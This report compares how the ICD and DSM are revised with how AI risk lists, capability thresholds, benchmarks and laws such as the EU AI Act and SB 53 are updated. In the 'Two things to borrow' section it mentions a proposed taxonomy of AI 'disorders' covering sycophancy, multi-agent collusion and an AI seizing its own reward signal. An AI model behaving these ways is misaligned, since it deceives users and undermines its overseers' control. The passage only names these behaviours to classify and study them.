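# Lessons from disease classification revisions for keeping AI risk categories current

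## What disease classifications and AI risk classifications are for

A classification is a published set of categories with rules for assigning cases to them. Two of the best known are medical. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the World Health Organization's list of diseases, injuries and causes of death. The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), published by the American Psychiatric Association, lists mental disorders and the criteria for diagnosing them. AI developers, regulators and test makers now also keep lists of the harms an AI system might cause and the abilities that might make one dangerous. They have been revising these lists for only a few years, while medical classifications have been revised for more than a century.

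### The two medical lists

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) began in 1893 as Bertillon's list of 161 causes of death, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision* (1995). The French government convened the revision conferences up to the Fifth, and the World Health Organization (WHO) took over with the Sixth. WHO's editions took effect in 1948, 1958, 1968, 1979, 1993 and 2022, according to its web page *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)*. The current edition, ICD-11, has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories, and WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 132 countries are at some stage of adopting it.

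Countries can be slow to adopt a new edition. The United States started coding deaths with the tenth edition in 1999, six years after it took effect elsewhere, having used the ninth for twenty years.

Governments use the ICD primarily to count deaths so that they can be compared across countries and decades. Hospitals use it to record what they treat. Many health systems also use it to set payments. They sort patients into groups by their coded diagnoses and pay the hospital a lump sum for each patient in a group. A committee that moves a condition from one category to another can therefore change a hospital's income as well as the statistics.

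The DSM is younger and narrower than the ICD. Its first edition appeared in 1952, followed by DSM-II in 1968, DSM-III in 1980, a revision of DSM-III in 1987, DSM-IV in 1994, a text revision in 2000 and DSM-5 in 2013, according to Psychiatric News' *Efforts to Describe Mental Illnesses Continue to Make Progress* (2019). Another text revision followed in 2022. The first two editions had little effect on the field. The big change came with DSM-III, which gave clinicians explicit diagnostic criteria, as the British psychiatrist Erwin Stengel had urged in a review for WHO in the 1950s. The American Psychiatric Association based DSM-II on the mental disorders section of the eighth ICD and has coordinated later editions with the ICD too, according to its *What is the DSM*.

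In daily work, though, clinicians mostly use the DSM to decide whether a person has a disorder, while coders use the ICD to decide which category to count a condition under after a doctor has named it.

### From a death certificate to one code

A death certificate shows how that counting works. In Part 1 of the international form, the doctor writes the chain of events that led to death, starting with the last event on the top line and giving the cause of each event on the line below it. Part 2 lists other conditions that contributed. The statistics office usually wants a single entry, the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain.

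The following certificate is a training example from *ICD-11 MMS* (Mortality and Morbidity Statistics), WHO's reference guide for coders.

| Place on the certificate | Condition | ICD-11 code |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1, line (a) | Acute gastrointestinal bleeding | ME24.90 |
| Part 1, line (b) | Cancer of the colon, unspecified | 2B90.Z |
| Part 2 | Cancer of the transverse colon | 2B90.2 |

The coder first gives every condition a code. Each code stands for a category, which contains all the cases that the classification treats as alike. A criterion is a requirement that a case must meet to belong to the category. The criteria for 2B90.2 are that the growth is malignant and that it is in the transverse colon, the middle part of the large bowel.

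The coder then applies the assignment rules in a fixed order. Under one rule, the coder takes the first condition on the lowest line in use and checks whether it could have caused everything above it. Colon cancer can cause bleeding, so 2B90.Z becomes the provisional answer. Under a later rule, if the certificate describes the same condition more exactly somewhere else, the coder uses that description. Part 2 gives a more exact description, so the code changes to 2B90.2, and the death is counted in the national figures as a death from cancer of the transverse colon. The bleeding, which a relative might name as the cause of death, does not appear in the single-cause table.

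The rejected code, 2B90.Z, is a residual category. If the doctor had left Part 2 empty, the death would have kept that code. WHO defines a classification as "an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive categories", and residual categories make the set exhaustive by giving every remaining case a place. "Unspecified" is for records too vague to place, and "other" is for precise records of conditions that the list has no category for. The distinction is useful because many "unspecified" deaths suggest that doctors are filling in certificates badly, while a growing number of "other" deaths suggests that the list is out of date.

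WHO instructs coders to follow these rules whether or not they seem medically correct, because the aim is useful statistics. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Instructions for Classification of Underlying and Multiple Causes of Death* (2021) calls the selection rules "somewhat arbitrary". The arbitrariness does little harm so long as everyone follows the same rules. Coders in Lima and Oslo can compare their totals because they applied the same conventions to the same sort of form. A change of convention can therefore change the totals even when nobody's health has changed.

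### What the AI lists decide

AI risk classifications come in at least three kinds, and they sort different things.

Some AI risk classifications are lists of hazards used to build safety tests. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024 with twelve hazard categories, among them violent crimes, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. For each category, the test makers wrote prompts meant to draw out a bad answer, and they graded each AI system on how often it gave one. They wrote no prompts for hazards outside these categories, so a system can earn a good grade and still respond very badly to a hazard missing from the list.

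Companies that build AI models use a second kind of classification, the capability threshold, which is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or a law calls for stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a level called "High" for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. It committed to having adequate safeguards in place before releasing any model that reached that level. These thresholds classify whole models, and the result affects whether and how the company releases them. The company that wrote the threshold also judges whether its model has crossed it.

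In law, the leading example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which classifies uses of AI. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act's article of prohibited practices and its annex of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. A provider whose product falls under the annex must run a risk management system, keep technical documentation, give information to the organizations that deploy the product and register it in an EU database, though not all the Act's obligations had taken effect by July 2026. The category therefore determines whether a company may sell a product and, if so, how much work it must do first. The same chatbot could fall under all three kinds of list, with one classifying its answers, another the model and the third its use in hiring.

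There are many more lists than these. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, set out to collect them, and by March 2025 had 65, from which they extracted 1,612 risks. Golpayegani and colleagues, writing in 2026, put the collection at 74 lists and 1,725 risks. The lists disagree a good deal. Slattery and colleagues found authors using the same word, "privacy" for instance, for different things. When they sorted everything into 24 subdomains of their own, the average document touched 8 of them and the fullest 19. (These are counts of what people have written about. They carry no information on how often any of it happens.)

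Slattery and colleagues built their scheme by starting from the existing classification that fitted best and revising it. Whenever a risk did not fit, they redefined a category, added one or changed the structure. One part of the scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk. It places 20 percent of the entries in a residual category, "other", which covers both risks with some third kind of cause and passages too ambiguous to classify. WHO would separate these two groups. Because the scheme combines them, readers cannot tell from the 20 percent figure whether it lacks a category or the source documents were vague.

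### Standing still and moving

A list that never changes has no place for new things. During the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO had to activate emergency codes for the disease in both the tenth and eleventh editions of its disease classification because neither included it. A list of AI risks can become outdated in the same way. Only 5 percent of the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed discuss risks from interactions between AI systems, so a test maker who copied a typical list from that literature and never updated it would have nowhere to put such a failure.

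If the list does change, the new figures no longer measure the same thing as the old ones. Until the eighth edition of the ICD dropped the rule, coders assumed that an aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery) was due to syphilis if the doctor had given no cause. A historian who plotted syphilis deaths across the change without knowing this could credit doctors with a fall that was partly due to the new coding rules.

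In *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, statisticians who run these systems (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) describe new editions as expensive and often very disruptive to statistics over time, but essential to keep up with medical science and to keep statistics comparable between countries. They measured the disruption by bridge coding, which means classifying the same deaths under both editions.

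Adding a category can also distort comparisons between versions of an AI safety test. Suppose a test has twelve categories of equal size, and a system gives bad answers to 2 percent of the prompts in each. The next version adds a thirteenth category of the same size, where the system fails 28 percent of the time. The same system's overall failure rate doubles to 4 percent, and a reader who sees only the two overall rates will conclude that it got worse. Leaving out the thirteenth category would have kept the rates comparable, but it would also have hidden the area where the system fails most often.

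The two fields differ most in how quickly their classifications change. ICD revisions have appeared about once a decade, with much longer gaps lately, and coders had years to prepare for each. Golpayegani and colleagues count seven versions of the AI Act's text between April 2021 and July 2024, and the first amendments to the finished law took effect in July 2026. The European Commission can also change the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Golpayegani and colleagues see the point of this, since AI changes quickly, but they note that companies cannot be sure what information they will need to have kept.

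### Two things to borrow from medicine

*Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the University of Tokyo and Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, proposes a field of that name that would treat AI malfunctions as diseases. A disease is any AI anomaly that someone can classify. A symptom is an instance that a user reports, diagnosis means putting the odd output into a category, and treatment means retraining the system, cleaning its data or adding guardrails. The paper starts from the fair complaint that people use "hallucination" for several different failures. A model that invents a fact because it retrieved nothing may need a different repair from one that does so because the style of the answer seemed to call for a fact.

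They built a prototype, DSA-1, whose name and form follow the DSM. The *Full Classification Overview* on the project's website lists 45 disorders in nine chapters, from Adversarial Susceptibility Disorder (A01) to Multi-Agent Collusive Emergence Disorder (I05). The list includes Pathological Sycophancy Disorder and Hallucination Disorder, which has three subtypes. The team rates severity from 1 (no identifiable harm to humans) to 4 (severe harm), and gave its sample case, a ChatGPT answer that falsely accused a user of murder, a 4.

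The proposal rests partly on a claim that AI systems resemble brains closely enough to have disorders like ours. For example, the researchers compare an AI that seizes control of its own reward signal to a person with an addiction. Readers can doubt this claim and still find the list of disorders useful, but the list has other problems. The researchers concede that they worked from public reports, which overrepresent well-known failures and those reported in English, and that they wrote the categories over several drafts with the help of language models and without expert consensus. The list also doesn't quite meet WHO's definition of a classification, because it has no "other" category and some of its categories seem to overlap. An overconfident system, for example, would seem to qualify for both Overconfidence Bias Disorder in one chapter and Confidence Calibration Disorder in another.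 Finally, the severity scale rates an AI system's disorder by the harm it does to people, whereas doctors usually stage a disease by its effects on the patient.

AI risk classification can also borrow medicine's practice of revising its categories, which is the subject of this report. This doesn't require AI systems to resemble patients. A model that gives competent help with a bioweapon is not malfunctioning in any medical sense, and a lawful hiring tool on the EU's high-risk list may be working perfectly. Someone still has to add, redefine and retire the categories that cover such systems, and people will still want to compare this year's results with last year's. Medicine's experience with committees, double coding and conversion tables is relevant to this work.

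Some of this second comparison has already been published. Golpayegani and colleagues worked on a related problem in software and law. They built a machine-readable vocabulary of AI risks while the AI Act was still moving through its seven texts, and added extra rounds to their method to handle the changes. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* briefly makes the link to medicine itself. It praises DSM-III for making psychiatric diagnosis reproducible, and proposes that expert panels set minimum criteria for AI disorders, try them on shared cases and measure how often two raters agree, using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. It then calls for "iterative revisions with transparent versioning".

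Most of that concerns reliability, which is whether two people using the same edition give the same case the same label. The proposal contains little about comparability between editions beyond the phrase about versioning. It has no procedure for taking failures diagnosed under DSA-1 and counting them again under DSA-2.

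## Who decides on changes, and how often

Jacques Bertillon led the first three revisions of the ICD, in 1900, 1910 and 1920, and sent the last draft to more than 500 people for comment, according to WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide*. His death in 1922 left the revision conferences without a leader, and a joint commission with the League of Nations drafted the next two editions. The work now involves about 300 people from some 70 countries, according to *WHO Family of International Classifications (FIC) Network*, a 2023 briefing for NCVHS, the US government's advisory committee on health statistics.

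AI risk lists are at an earlier stage than disease classifications. One company issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its own board approved them.

### From proposal to release

Anyone can propose a change to ICD-11. In February 2020, for instance, someone whose website follows revisions of the ICD and the DSM asked WHO to drop "benign" from "benign myalgic encephalomyelitis", an old name for chronic fatigue syndrome. One argument, according to Dx Revision Watch's *A round up of updates on ICD-11*, was that WHO had already dropped the word from ICD-10.

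Proposals go onto an online maintenance platform, which holds an unreleased working copy of the classification. WHO lets anyone with an account write proposals or comments there. Proposers give their name, affiliation and any conflict of interest, and make their case in about 500 words with references. Someone who wants a new code must also explain how coders would record the case without it. If the change would affect the statistics, the proposer must describe the effect, for example by giving the number of cases involved.

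WHO sends incomplete proposals back. Its own team handles typing errors, synonyms and exclusion notes, which tell coders that a condition belongs under another code. WHO holds proposals that need expert review until February 28, then sends them together to the relevant groups. These groups work in parallel and comment in two rounds, the first lasting two months and the second lasting one.

Two committees matter most in deciding on changes. The Medical and Scientific Advisory Committee assesses whether a proposal is medically correct, and the Classification and Statistics Advisory Committee assesses how it would affect the classification and the statistics. A small group within the statistics committee first recommends accepting or rejecting the proposal, and posts any modifications, with reasons, in the proposal's public comments. The full statistics committee then votes.

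The voters come from member states and from WHO's collaborating centres, which WHO's *Use of expert networks to strengthen the global system for classifying disease* (2026) describes as government technical institutions that manage health classifications in their own countries. The medical committee's two co-chairs may comment at the statistics committee's meetings but cannot vote. The people who will have to produce the statistics therefore hold the votes, and the medical specialists advise them. Dx Revision Watch's *Update on classification of PVFS, ME, CFS for ICD-11* (2020) records that while WHO was drafting ICD-11, the specialist groups for each topic also only advised, and WHO's classification experts and a steering group took the final decisions.

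The statistics committee decides by consensus. If its members cannot agree, they put the proposal off to a later cycle or settle it face to face. The committee finalizes its recommendations at the network's annual meeting in October and sends them to WHO, which makes the final decision.

Even then the change isn't in use, because countries code from a released version that WHO publishes separately from the working copy. In January 2020 WHO approved some exclusion notes for a diagnosis called bodily distress disorder and entered them in the working copy. In August, as Dx Revision Watch complained, the released version still lacked them because WHO had not updated it since April 2019. Nobody had processed the request about "benign" in six months, and hundreds of other proposals were also waiting.

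The present timetable is more regular. A proposal that arrives by the end of February should get a decision in October. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), the national health statistics agency, expected the 2025 release in February 2025, so a reviewed change can reach users about a year after it is proposed. WHO's written timetable is slower, with releases at the end of September for use from the following January at the earliest. That would make the wait nearly two years, part of which is for translation.

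### A growing queue

The medical committee made recommendations on 56 proposals in 2023, double its earlier rate, according to NCVHS. That year the statistics committee also began voting on changes to the *Reference Guide*, and its workload rose sharply. By then the network had processed 17,300 proposals for ICD-11. Many of those presumably date from the years when WHO was still drafting the edition, and spelling corrections don't need to go to the medical committee.

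AIHW's *Health Classifications Update #7* reports that the statistics committee considered 385 proposals for ICD-11 and 40 for the *Reference Guide* in 2024. It accepted more than 150, about double the number in previous years. AIHW's *ICD-11 Newsletter July 2024* links the extra work to countries translating ICD-11 or testing it for their own purposes, which is when people find gaps.

The network has tried to speed up decisions. In 2023 it planned a working group to improve the statistics committee's process, and the committee now votes in rounds before the annual meeting. Only 72 of the 385 ICD-11 proposals were left for the October 2024 meeting. In 2025 the first round, which ended in June, covered 120 proposals for ICD-11 and 50 for the *Reference Guide*. The second covered another 75 for ICD-11 and 25 for the *Reference Guide*, according to AIHW's *Health Classifications Update #8* (2025).

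By the summer of 2025, the committee had already handled more *Reference Guide* proposals than in all of 2024. But these counts only measure work done, and a committee can double its output without shortening the average proposer's wait.

### A separate schedule for each kind of change

WHO doesn't put every approved change into the next release. How long a change waits depends on what it would disturb.

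| Kind of change to ICD-11 | How often WHO makes it |
|---|---|
| New index terms | At any time |
| Detail finer than the four- and five-character codes | Every year, or twice a year if national clinical versions need it |
| The four- and five-character codes | Every five years, or sooner for an urgent public health need |
| Rules for coding causes of death and illness | Every ten years |
| Renumbering, reordering, or inserting a category between two neighbors | Only in a new revision |

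WHO says the schedule keeps mortality statistics stable while letting the codes for illness change faster. Countries use the four- and five-character codes in their international reports, so changing those codes alters tables that people compare across countries. Finer codes mostly matter to hospitals and specialists within one country, and they can change sooner because they still add up to the same totals.

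Changes to the coding rules have the longest wait because they affect so many deaths. While a new code for a rare cancer affects only the few death certificates that mention it, a new rule for choosing the underlying cause applies to every certificate that lists more than one condition, and could move deaths between hundreds of categories in a single year.

ICD-11's codes complicate the changes in the last row, because each code shows where a category sits in the hierarchy. Moving a category would mean giving new codes to it and everything under it. A new category therefore has to go at the end of its group, just before the residual categories, even if it belongs in the middle. WHO froze the codes in February 2020, almost two years before ICD-11 took effect.

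WHO and its predecessors took about a century to arrive at this arrangement. In 1898 the American Public Health Association suggested revising the list every ten years, and governments roughly kept to that schedule for decades. By the time WHO was preparing the tenth edition, it had concluded that ten years was too short a time between full revisions. Consultation took so long that work on each edition had to begin before anyone had used the previous one long enough to evaluate it. But ten years was also too long to wait to add a new disease. The 1989 revision conference heard that new diseases had appeared during the life of the ninth edition and that there had been no mechanism for adding them.

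In 2000, WHO began updating ICD-10 between revisions, and the ICD-11 schedule builds on that practice. The schedule may even replace major revisions for a while. NCVHS notes that there is "no talk of an ICD-12".

### The DSM and its owner

The DSM belongs to a single professional body, the American Psychiatric Association, which has more than 39,200 physician members. No government votes on changes to it. The association appointed large task forces for DSM-III, DSM-IV and DSM-5, which were published at intervals of 14 and 19 years.

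After DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association stopped holding all changes for the next edition. It accepts proposals through its website at any time. A steering committee reviews them and puts the promising ones out for public comment, and the association's board and assembly give final approval. Prolonged grief disorder entered the manual through this process in 2022.

The association may now go further. In January 2026 it published five papers on the manual's future, which a committee set up by its board in 2024 had debated for a year. American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) lists the committee's chair, two vice chairs and 14 voting members, and mentions a proposal to rename the book the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*. The committee wants the manual to become an online "living document", according to the summary in Psychiatry at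 the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM*. The association would invite improvements in regular cycles, judge them by published criteria and add them when they were ready. The committee also wants people who have lived with mental illness to take part as experts.

One part of the plan resembles WHO's separation of fast changes from slow ones. The new manual would have a section for biological measures such as blood tests and brain scans, although outside Alzheimer's disease almost none is good enough yet for routine diagnosis. The committee wants the section in place so that it can add a measure once the evidence supports it. At least at first, it could do so without rewriting the diagnoses.

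The article's author, a practicing clinician, barely objects to frequent updating but criticizes other parts of the plan, including its omission of psychological factors such as personality traits. Two other complaints concern how the association makes its decisions: the manual presents all diagnoses as if they had equally strong evidence, and it rarely explains its choice of thresholds. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, said of the five symptoms required for depression that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". For prolonged grief disorder, the committee reportedly chose to require twelve months of grief, which was more cautious than the research supported, to avoid a public backlash.

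These complaints would matter more if the manual changed every year. A psychiatrist can learn one arbitrary threshold and use it for two decades. If the threshold moves often, researchers need to know why it moved and which version each patient met. Otherwise, a five-year drug trial could recruit its first and last patients under different definitions of the same disorder. The proposed new name isn't reassuring on this point, since the committee wants to drop "Statistical" because the manual is no longer simply for collecting statistics.

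### Companies that write their own thresholds

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards they call for. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the board's members. The company must publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

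The trustees cannot veto a change to a threshold, but since April 2026 they have been able to veto the choice of outside reviewers for the company's risk reports, which apply the policy to particular models. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Neither arrangement gives outsiders a say in setting the thresholds.

Anthropic is fairly open about what it has changed. Its updates page (Anthropic, 2026) gives reasons for each version and links a redline, a copy with every change marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists no redline for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which made the biggest changes. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would have been nearly unreadable, and the company published a separate explanation instead.

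Readers can influence the text only after it is in force. Some pointed out that the February 2026 version was ambiguous about what "doubling" the rate of AI progress meant, and Anthropic clarified the wording 37 days later. Someone proposing a change at WHO would have been unlikely to get a first committee comment in that time.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a company can rewrite the thresholds used to classify its own models. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's own threshold for automating AI research, but added that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, on February 24, it replaced the whole scheme that contained the threshold. Anthropic gave reasons for the change, chiefly that one developer acting alone cannot keep the overall risk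 low, and the timing doesn't prove that the difficult assessment played a part.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Many people took that as a binding promise. Holden Karnofsky, giving a personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the rewrite to upset some of them and pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He is right, and so a voluntary threshold restrains a company only as long as its board chooses to keep it.

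### Test makers and legislators

Test consortia are only slightly more independent of the companies they test. The members of MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety test, include Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all build the kind of systems it grades. However, none of the three controls the hazard list alone, and the working group that writes it includes universities and other outsiders. The group released a public trial version in April 2024 that named thirteen hazards and had tests for seven of them. Version 1.0 followed eight months later with tests for twelve.

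Legislators have to decide in advance which parts of a law somebody else may update. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission update the list of high-risk uses. Under Article 7, the Commission may add a use if it falls within an area the list already covers, such as employment or education, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. It may also amend or remove entries. So the Commission could add a new kind of hiring software by itself, but it would need new legislation to add a new area.

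The Commission can also change the Act's compute threshold. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend this figure when necessary to keep up with the technology, such as when better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

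The Commission makes both kinds of change by delegated act, usually after publishing a draft for four weeks of public feedback. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, then has three months to block the change and can extend that period by another three. The Commission must review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, but changing the list of banned practices requires Parliament and the Council to pass a law. The first amendments to the Act took effect only about eight months after the Commission proposed them in November 2025.

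California's legislature kept more control. SB 53, the state's law on the largest AI models, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider federal and international thresholds and input from academics, companies and others. The department can only recommend changes, and legislators must vote to adopt them.

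The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident, is not on the list for annual review. Anthropic uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk" in its own policy and addresses the legal definition in separate documents.

SB 53 also affects how companies revise their lists. A large developer must review its published safety framework at least once a year. It can make material changes without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

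### How the deciders compare

| List | Who approves a change | Outside comment beforehand | Published reasons | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-11 | WHO, on the advice of a committee of government bodies | On every proposal | Recommendations posted with the proposal | From continuous to every ten years |
| DSM | The American Psychiatric Association | On proposals its committee favors | Often thin on thresholds | Once 14 to 19 years, now continuous |
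| Anthropic's thresholds | Anthropic's board | None required | Changelog for every version | Five versions in 134 days |
| AILuminate hazards | MLCommons | Through the working group and a trial version | Technical papers | Eight months from trial to version 1.0 |
| EU high-risk uses and compute threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Usually four weeks | Published with the act | Yearly review of the uses; threshold as needed |
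| SB 53 definitions | California's legislature | Through the department and hearings | Department's annual report | Yearly review, then a vote |

Medicine and AI differ most in how independent the people who decide on categories are. Some groups involved in disease classification do have a stake in it. The nine nongovernmental organizations in WHO's classification network include the World Federation of Chiropractic and the International Association for the Study of Pain, whose members treat conditions on the list. However, the votes on the statistics committee belong to government institutions, which mainly need usable figures. Psychiatrists have a more direct stake in their own list, because they diagnose patients with it and are often paid according to those diagnoses. An AI company could have more to lose than a psychiatrist, since a risk threshold might force it to cancel a product launch.

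The ranking is less predictable when it comes to publishing reasons for changes. In its changelog, Anthropic explains why it dropped one threshold and reworded another, and admits that the threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". Psychiatrists never got an equally frank explanation of the five-symptom threshold for depression in the manual itself. But the changelog contains only Anthropic's reasons for its final decisions, whereas WHO's proposers and reviewers argue in public before a decision, and the losing arguments stay on the platform for anyone to read.

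### Whether AI moves too fast for committees

Committee revision could still work for AI, but an annual schedule may be too slow. WHO takes about a year to get a reviewed change to users. In 2026 Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in less than five months, and a committee that met every October would not have met during that time.

But WHO would treat those versions as different kinds of change. The table below sorts all of Anthropic's versions by their effect on the list of thresholds.

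| Version | Effective date | Effect on the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First list |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | One new, one reduced to a checkpoint for further testing |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | One new, one split in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | None |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | One reworded |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | None |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | One reworded |
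| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | One reworded |

The list itself changed three times after the first version, at intervals of about thirteen, five and eleven months. An annual committee could have handled two of those changes without much delay. The fast pace of revision in 2026 came mostly from rewording and procedural changes, such as how many employees must see an unredacted risk report. WHO makes similar procedural changes to its own guide every year without harming anyone's statistics.

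Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July, each time because discussion had turned up a problem. With a yearly cycle, the company would have spent months judging powerful models by a definition it already believed was wrong. Mortality statisticians seldom face this problem, because a poorly worded category for a heart condition doesn't affect an imminent product release. WHO allows a fast track for urgent proposals when delay would be dangerous, and it used emergency codes for COVID-19. A committee on AI thresholds would need the same power and would probably use it more often.

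Much of the ICD's slowness also comes from its size. The network has to consider hundreds of proposals a year for a classification with more than 17,000 categories, then wait while countries translate the results and reprogram their systems. Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds, which a committee could read in a morning, so WHO's year-long cycle is a poor guide to how long outside review of an AI list would have to take.

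Frequent reviews can be less thorough, as Anthropic found with its tests. The first version of its policy required a full round of evaluations every three months. The company finished one round three days late and found that the schedule was leading staff to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. AI development had not slowed, but proper testing took longer than the schedule allowed, so in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months.

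In the same revision, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in the policy. The company explained that its best tests changed so often that having the board approve them in advance was impractical. The board kept control of the thresholds and staff took over the tests, which is roughly how WHO separates its index terms from its reporting codes. The EU similarly let the Commission amend the high-risk list but left changes to the banned practices to legislators.

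Anthropic divides changes no further than that. Within the policy, one rule covers everything from a corrected typo to a new threshold, and either can take effect on the day the public first sees it. WHO would correct the typo at once but adopt the new threshold only after outsiders had commented on it and the people who rely on the figures had voted.

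## Adding and removing categories under evidence and pressure

Committees need a standard for judging proposals. The American Psychiatric Association wants years of research before it adds a disorder to the DSM, WHO can assign a code to a new disease within weeks, and OpenAI has published five criteria a risk must meet to get onto its main list. But protest, commercial interests and worries about stigma have also affected what gets added to or removed from these lists.

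### What a new disorder has to prove

Anyone who proposes a new diagnosis for the DSM must show that the condition meets the manual's general definition of a mental disorder. They also need strong evidence that the diagnosis is valid, meaning that it identifies a real and distinct condition, and evidence that clinicians can apply it reliably. The diagnosis must be useful, for instance by identifying patients who now get no suitable treatment, and must not overlap much with existing diagnoses. Its benefits must also outweigh its harms, including false positives and any social or legal trouble it might cause patients.

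Validity is usually the hardest of these to establish. To assess it, researchers look at what comes before the condition (for example, whether it runs in families), what accompanies it, and what follows, such as a predictable course or a response to a particular treatment.

A condition with promising but insufficient evidence can go on a holding list called "conditions for further study". DSM-5 had eight of these in 2013, including caffeine use disorder and internet gaming disorder. Each has draft criteria so that researchers can study the same condition, but the manual warns clinicians not to diagnose patients with them. Binge eating disorder spent 19 years on the equivalent list in DSM-IV before it became an official diagnosis in DSM-5.

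Prolonged grief disorder moved from the holding list to a full diagnosis in nine years. People with this disorder yearn for someone who has died, or think about little else, nearly every day long after the death. Two research groups had proposed rival criteria before DSM-5, and the association put a compromise on the holding list under the name "persistent complex bereavement disorder". There was already some evidence that a separate diagnosis could help patients. In a 2005 trial by Katherine Shear and colleagues, 51 percent of patients responded to a therapy designed for this kind of grief, against 28 percent of those given a standard therapy for depression. The association held a workshop in 2019, invited public comment in 2020 and settled on simpler criteria. Holly Prigerson and colleagues then tested the new criteria on Yale, Utrecht and Oxford data about bereaved people.

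Many of the objections to adding prolonged grief disorder to DSM-5-TR in 2022 had little to do with data. Gen Re, a reinsurance company, reported in its review of the edition that some people welcomed the disorder as timely after the deaths and disrupted funerals of the pandemic, while others thought it added to "confusion and stigmatisation". Critics feared that doctors would treat ordinary mourning as an illness. The disorder was added because of evidence, but such criticism reportedly led to the cautious requirement that doctors wait twelve months after a death before diagnosing it. ICD-11, which already included the disorder, requires only six.

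Financial pressure on diagnostic categories comes mostly through insurance. Gen Re explains that insurers use these categories to assess applicants, word exclusions and handle claims. A newly added diagnosis might therefore help a widow get her therapy paid for, but then count against her the next time she applies for coverage.

### Codes held in reserve

WHO had to classify COVID-19 without waiting nine years for research. It keeps some ICD-10 codes unassigned for emergencies so that hospital software can accept them as soon as they are needed. WHO had used one in 2019 for lung disorders related to vaping. In early 2020 it assigned the next one, U07.1, to COVID-19, and in March it added U07.2 for patients whom doctors diagnosed without a positive test. Later that year it added codes for after-effects, including long COVID.

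The criterion for adding the category was that people were dying of something new and countries needed to count them. WHO handled uncertain diagnoses by creating two codes, one for confirmed cases and one for suspected cases. A country with few test kits could therefore count its suspected deaths separately, and statisticians could later include or exclude them.

This route offers little protection against mistakes, so it works best for categories that are easy to withdraw. WHO can retire an unneeded emergency code with almost no disruption, but a psychiatric diagnosis is harder to withdraw because it can stay in a patient's records for life.

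### The removal of homosexuality

The first two editions of the DSM listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Evidence against this dated from at least 1957, when the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of 30 gay and 30 straight men. Experts who were given the men's personality test results could not tell which men were gay. The American Psychiatric Association nevertheless kept the entry in the second edition in 1968. Gay activists began disrupting its annual meetings in 1970. At the 1972 meeting a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, spoke in a mask as "Dr. H. Anonymous" because he feared for his career.

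Robert Spitzer, a member of the association's committee on terminology, met the activists and proposed that a condition should count as a mental disorder only if it regularly causes distress or impairs a person's ability to function socially. Many gay people were content and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself did not qualify. In December 1973 the trustees voted 13 to 0, with two abstentions, to remove it.

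Opponents, several of them psychoanalysts who treated homosexuality as an illness, then gathered enough signatures to force a vote of the whole membership. In April 1974 the members upheld the decision by 5,854 votes to 3,810, or 61 percent of those who took a side. The result would have been reversed if about a thousand supporters had switched sides.

Critics of psychiatry have cited this vote ever since, because a ballot cannot establish whether something is a disease. The political scientist Ronald Bayer recounts in *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (1981) that, during the campaign, prominent psychiatrists signed a letter urging members to uphold the decision. The letter did not disclose that the National Gay Task Force had helped arrange it and paid for the mailing.

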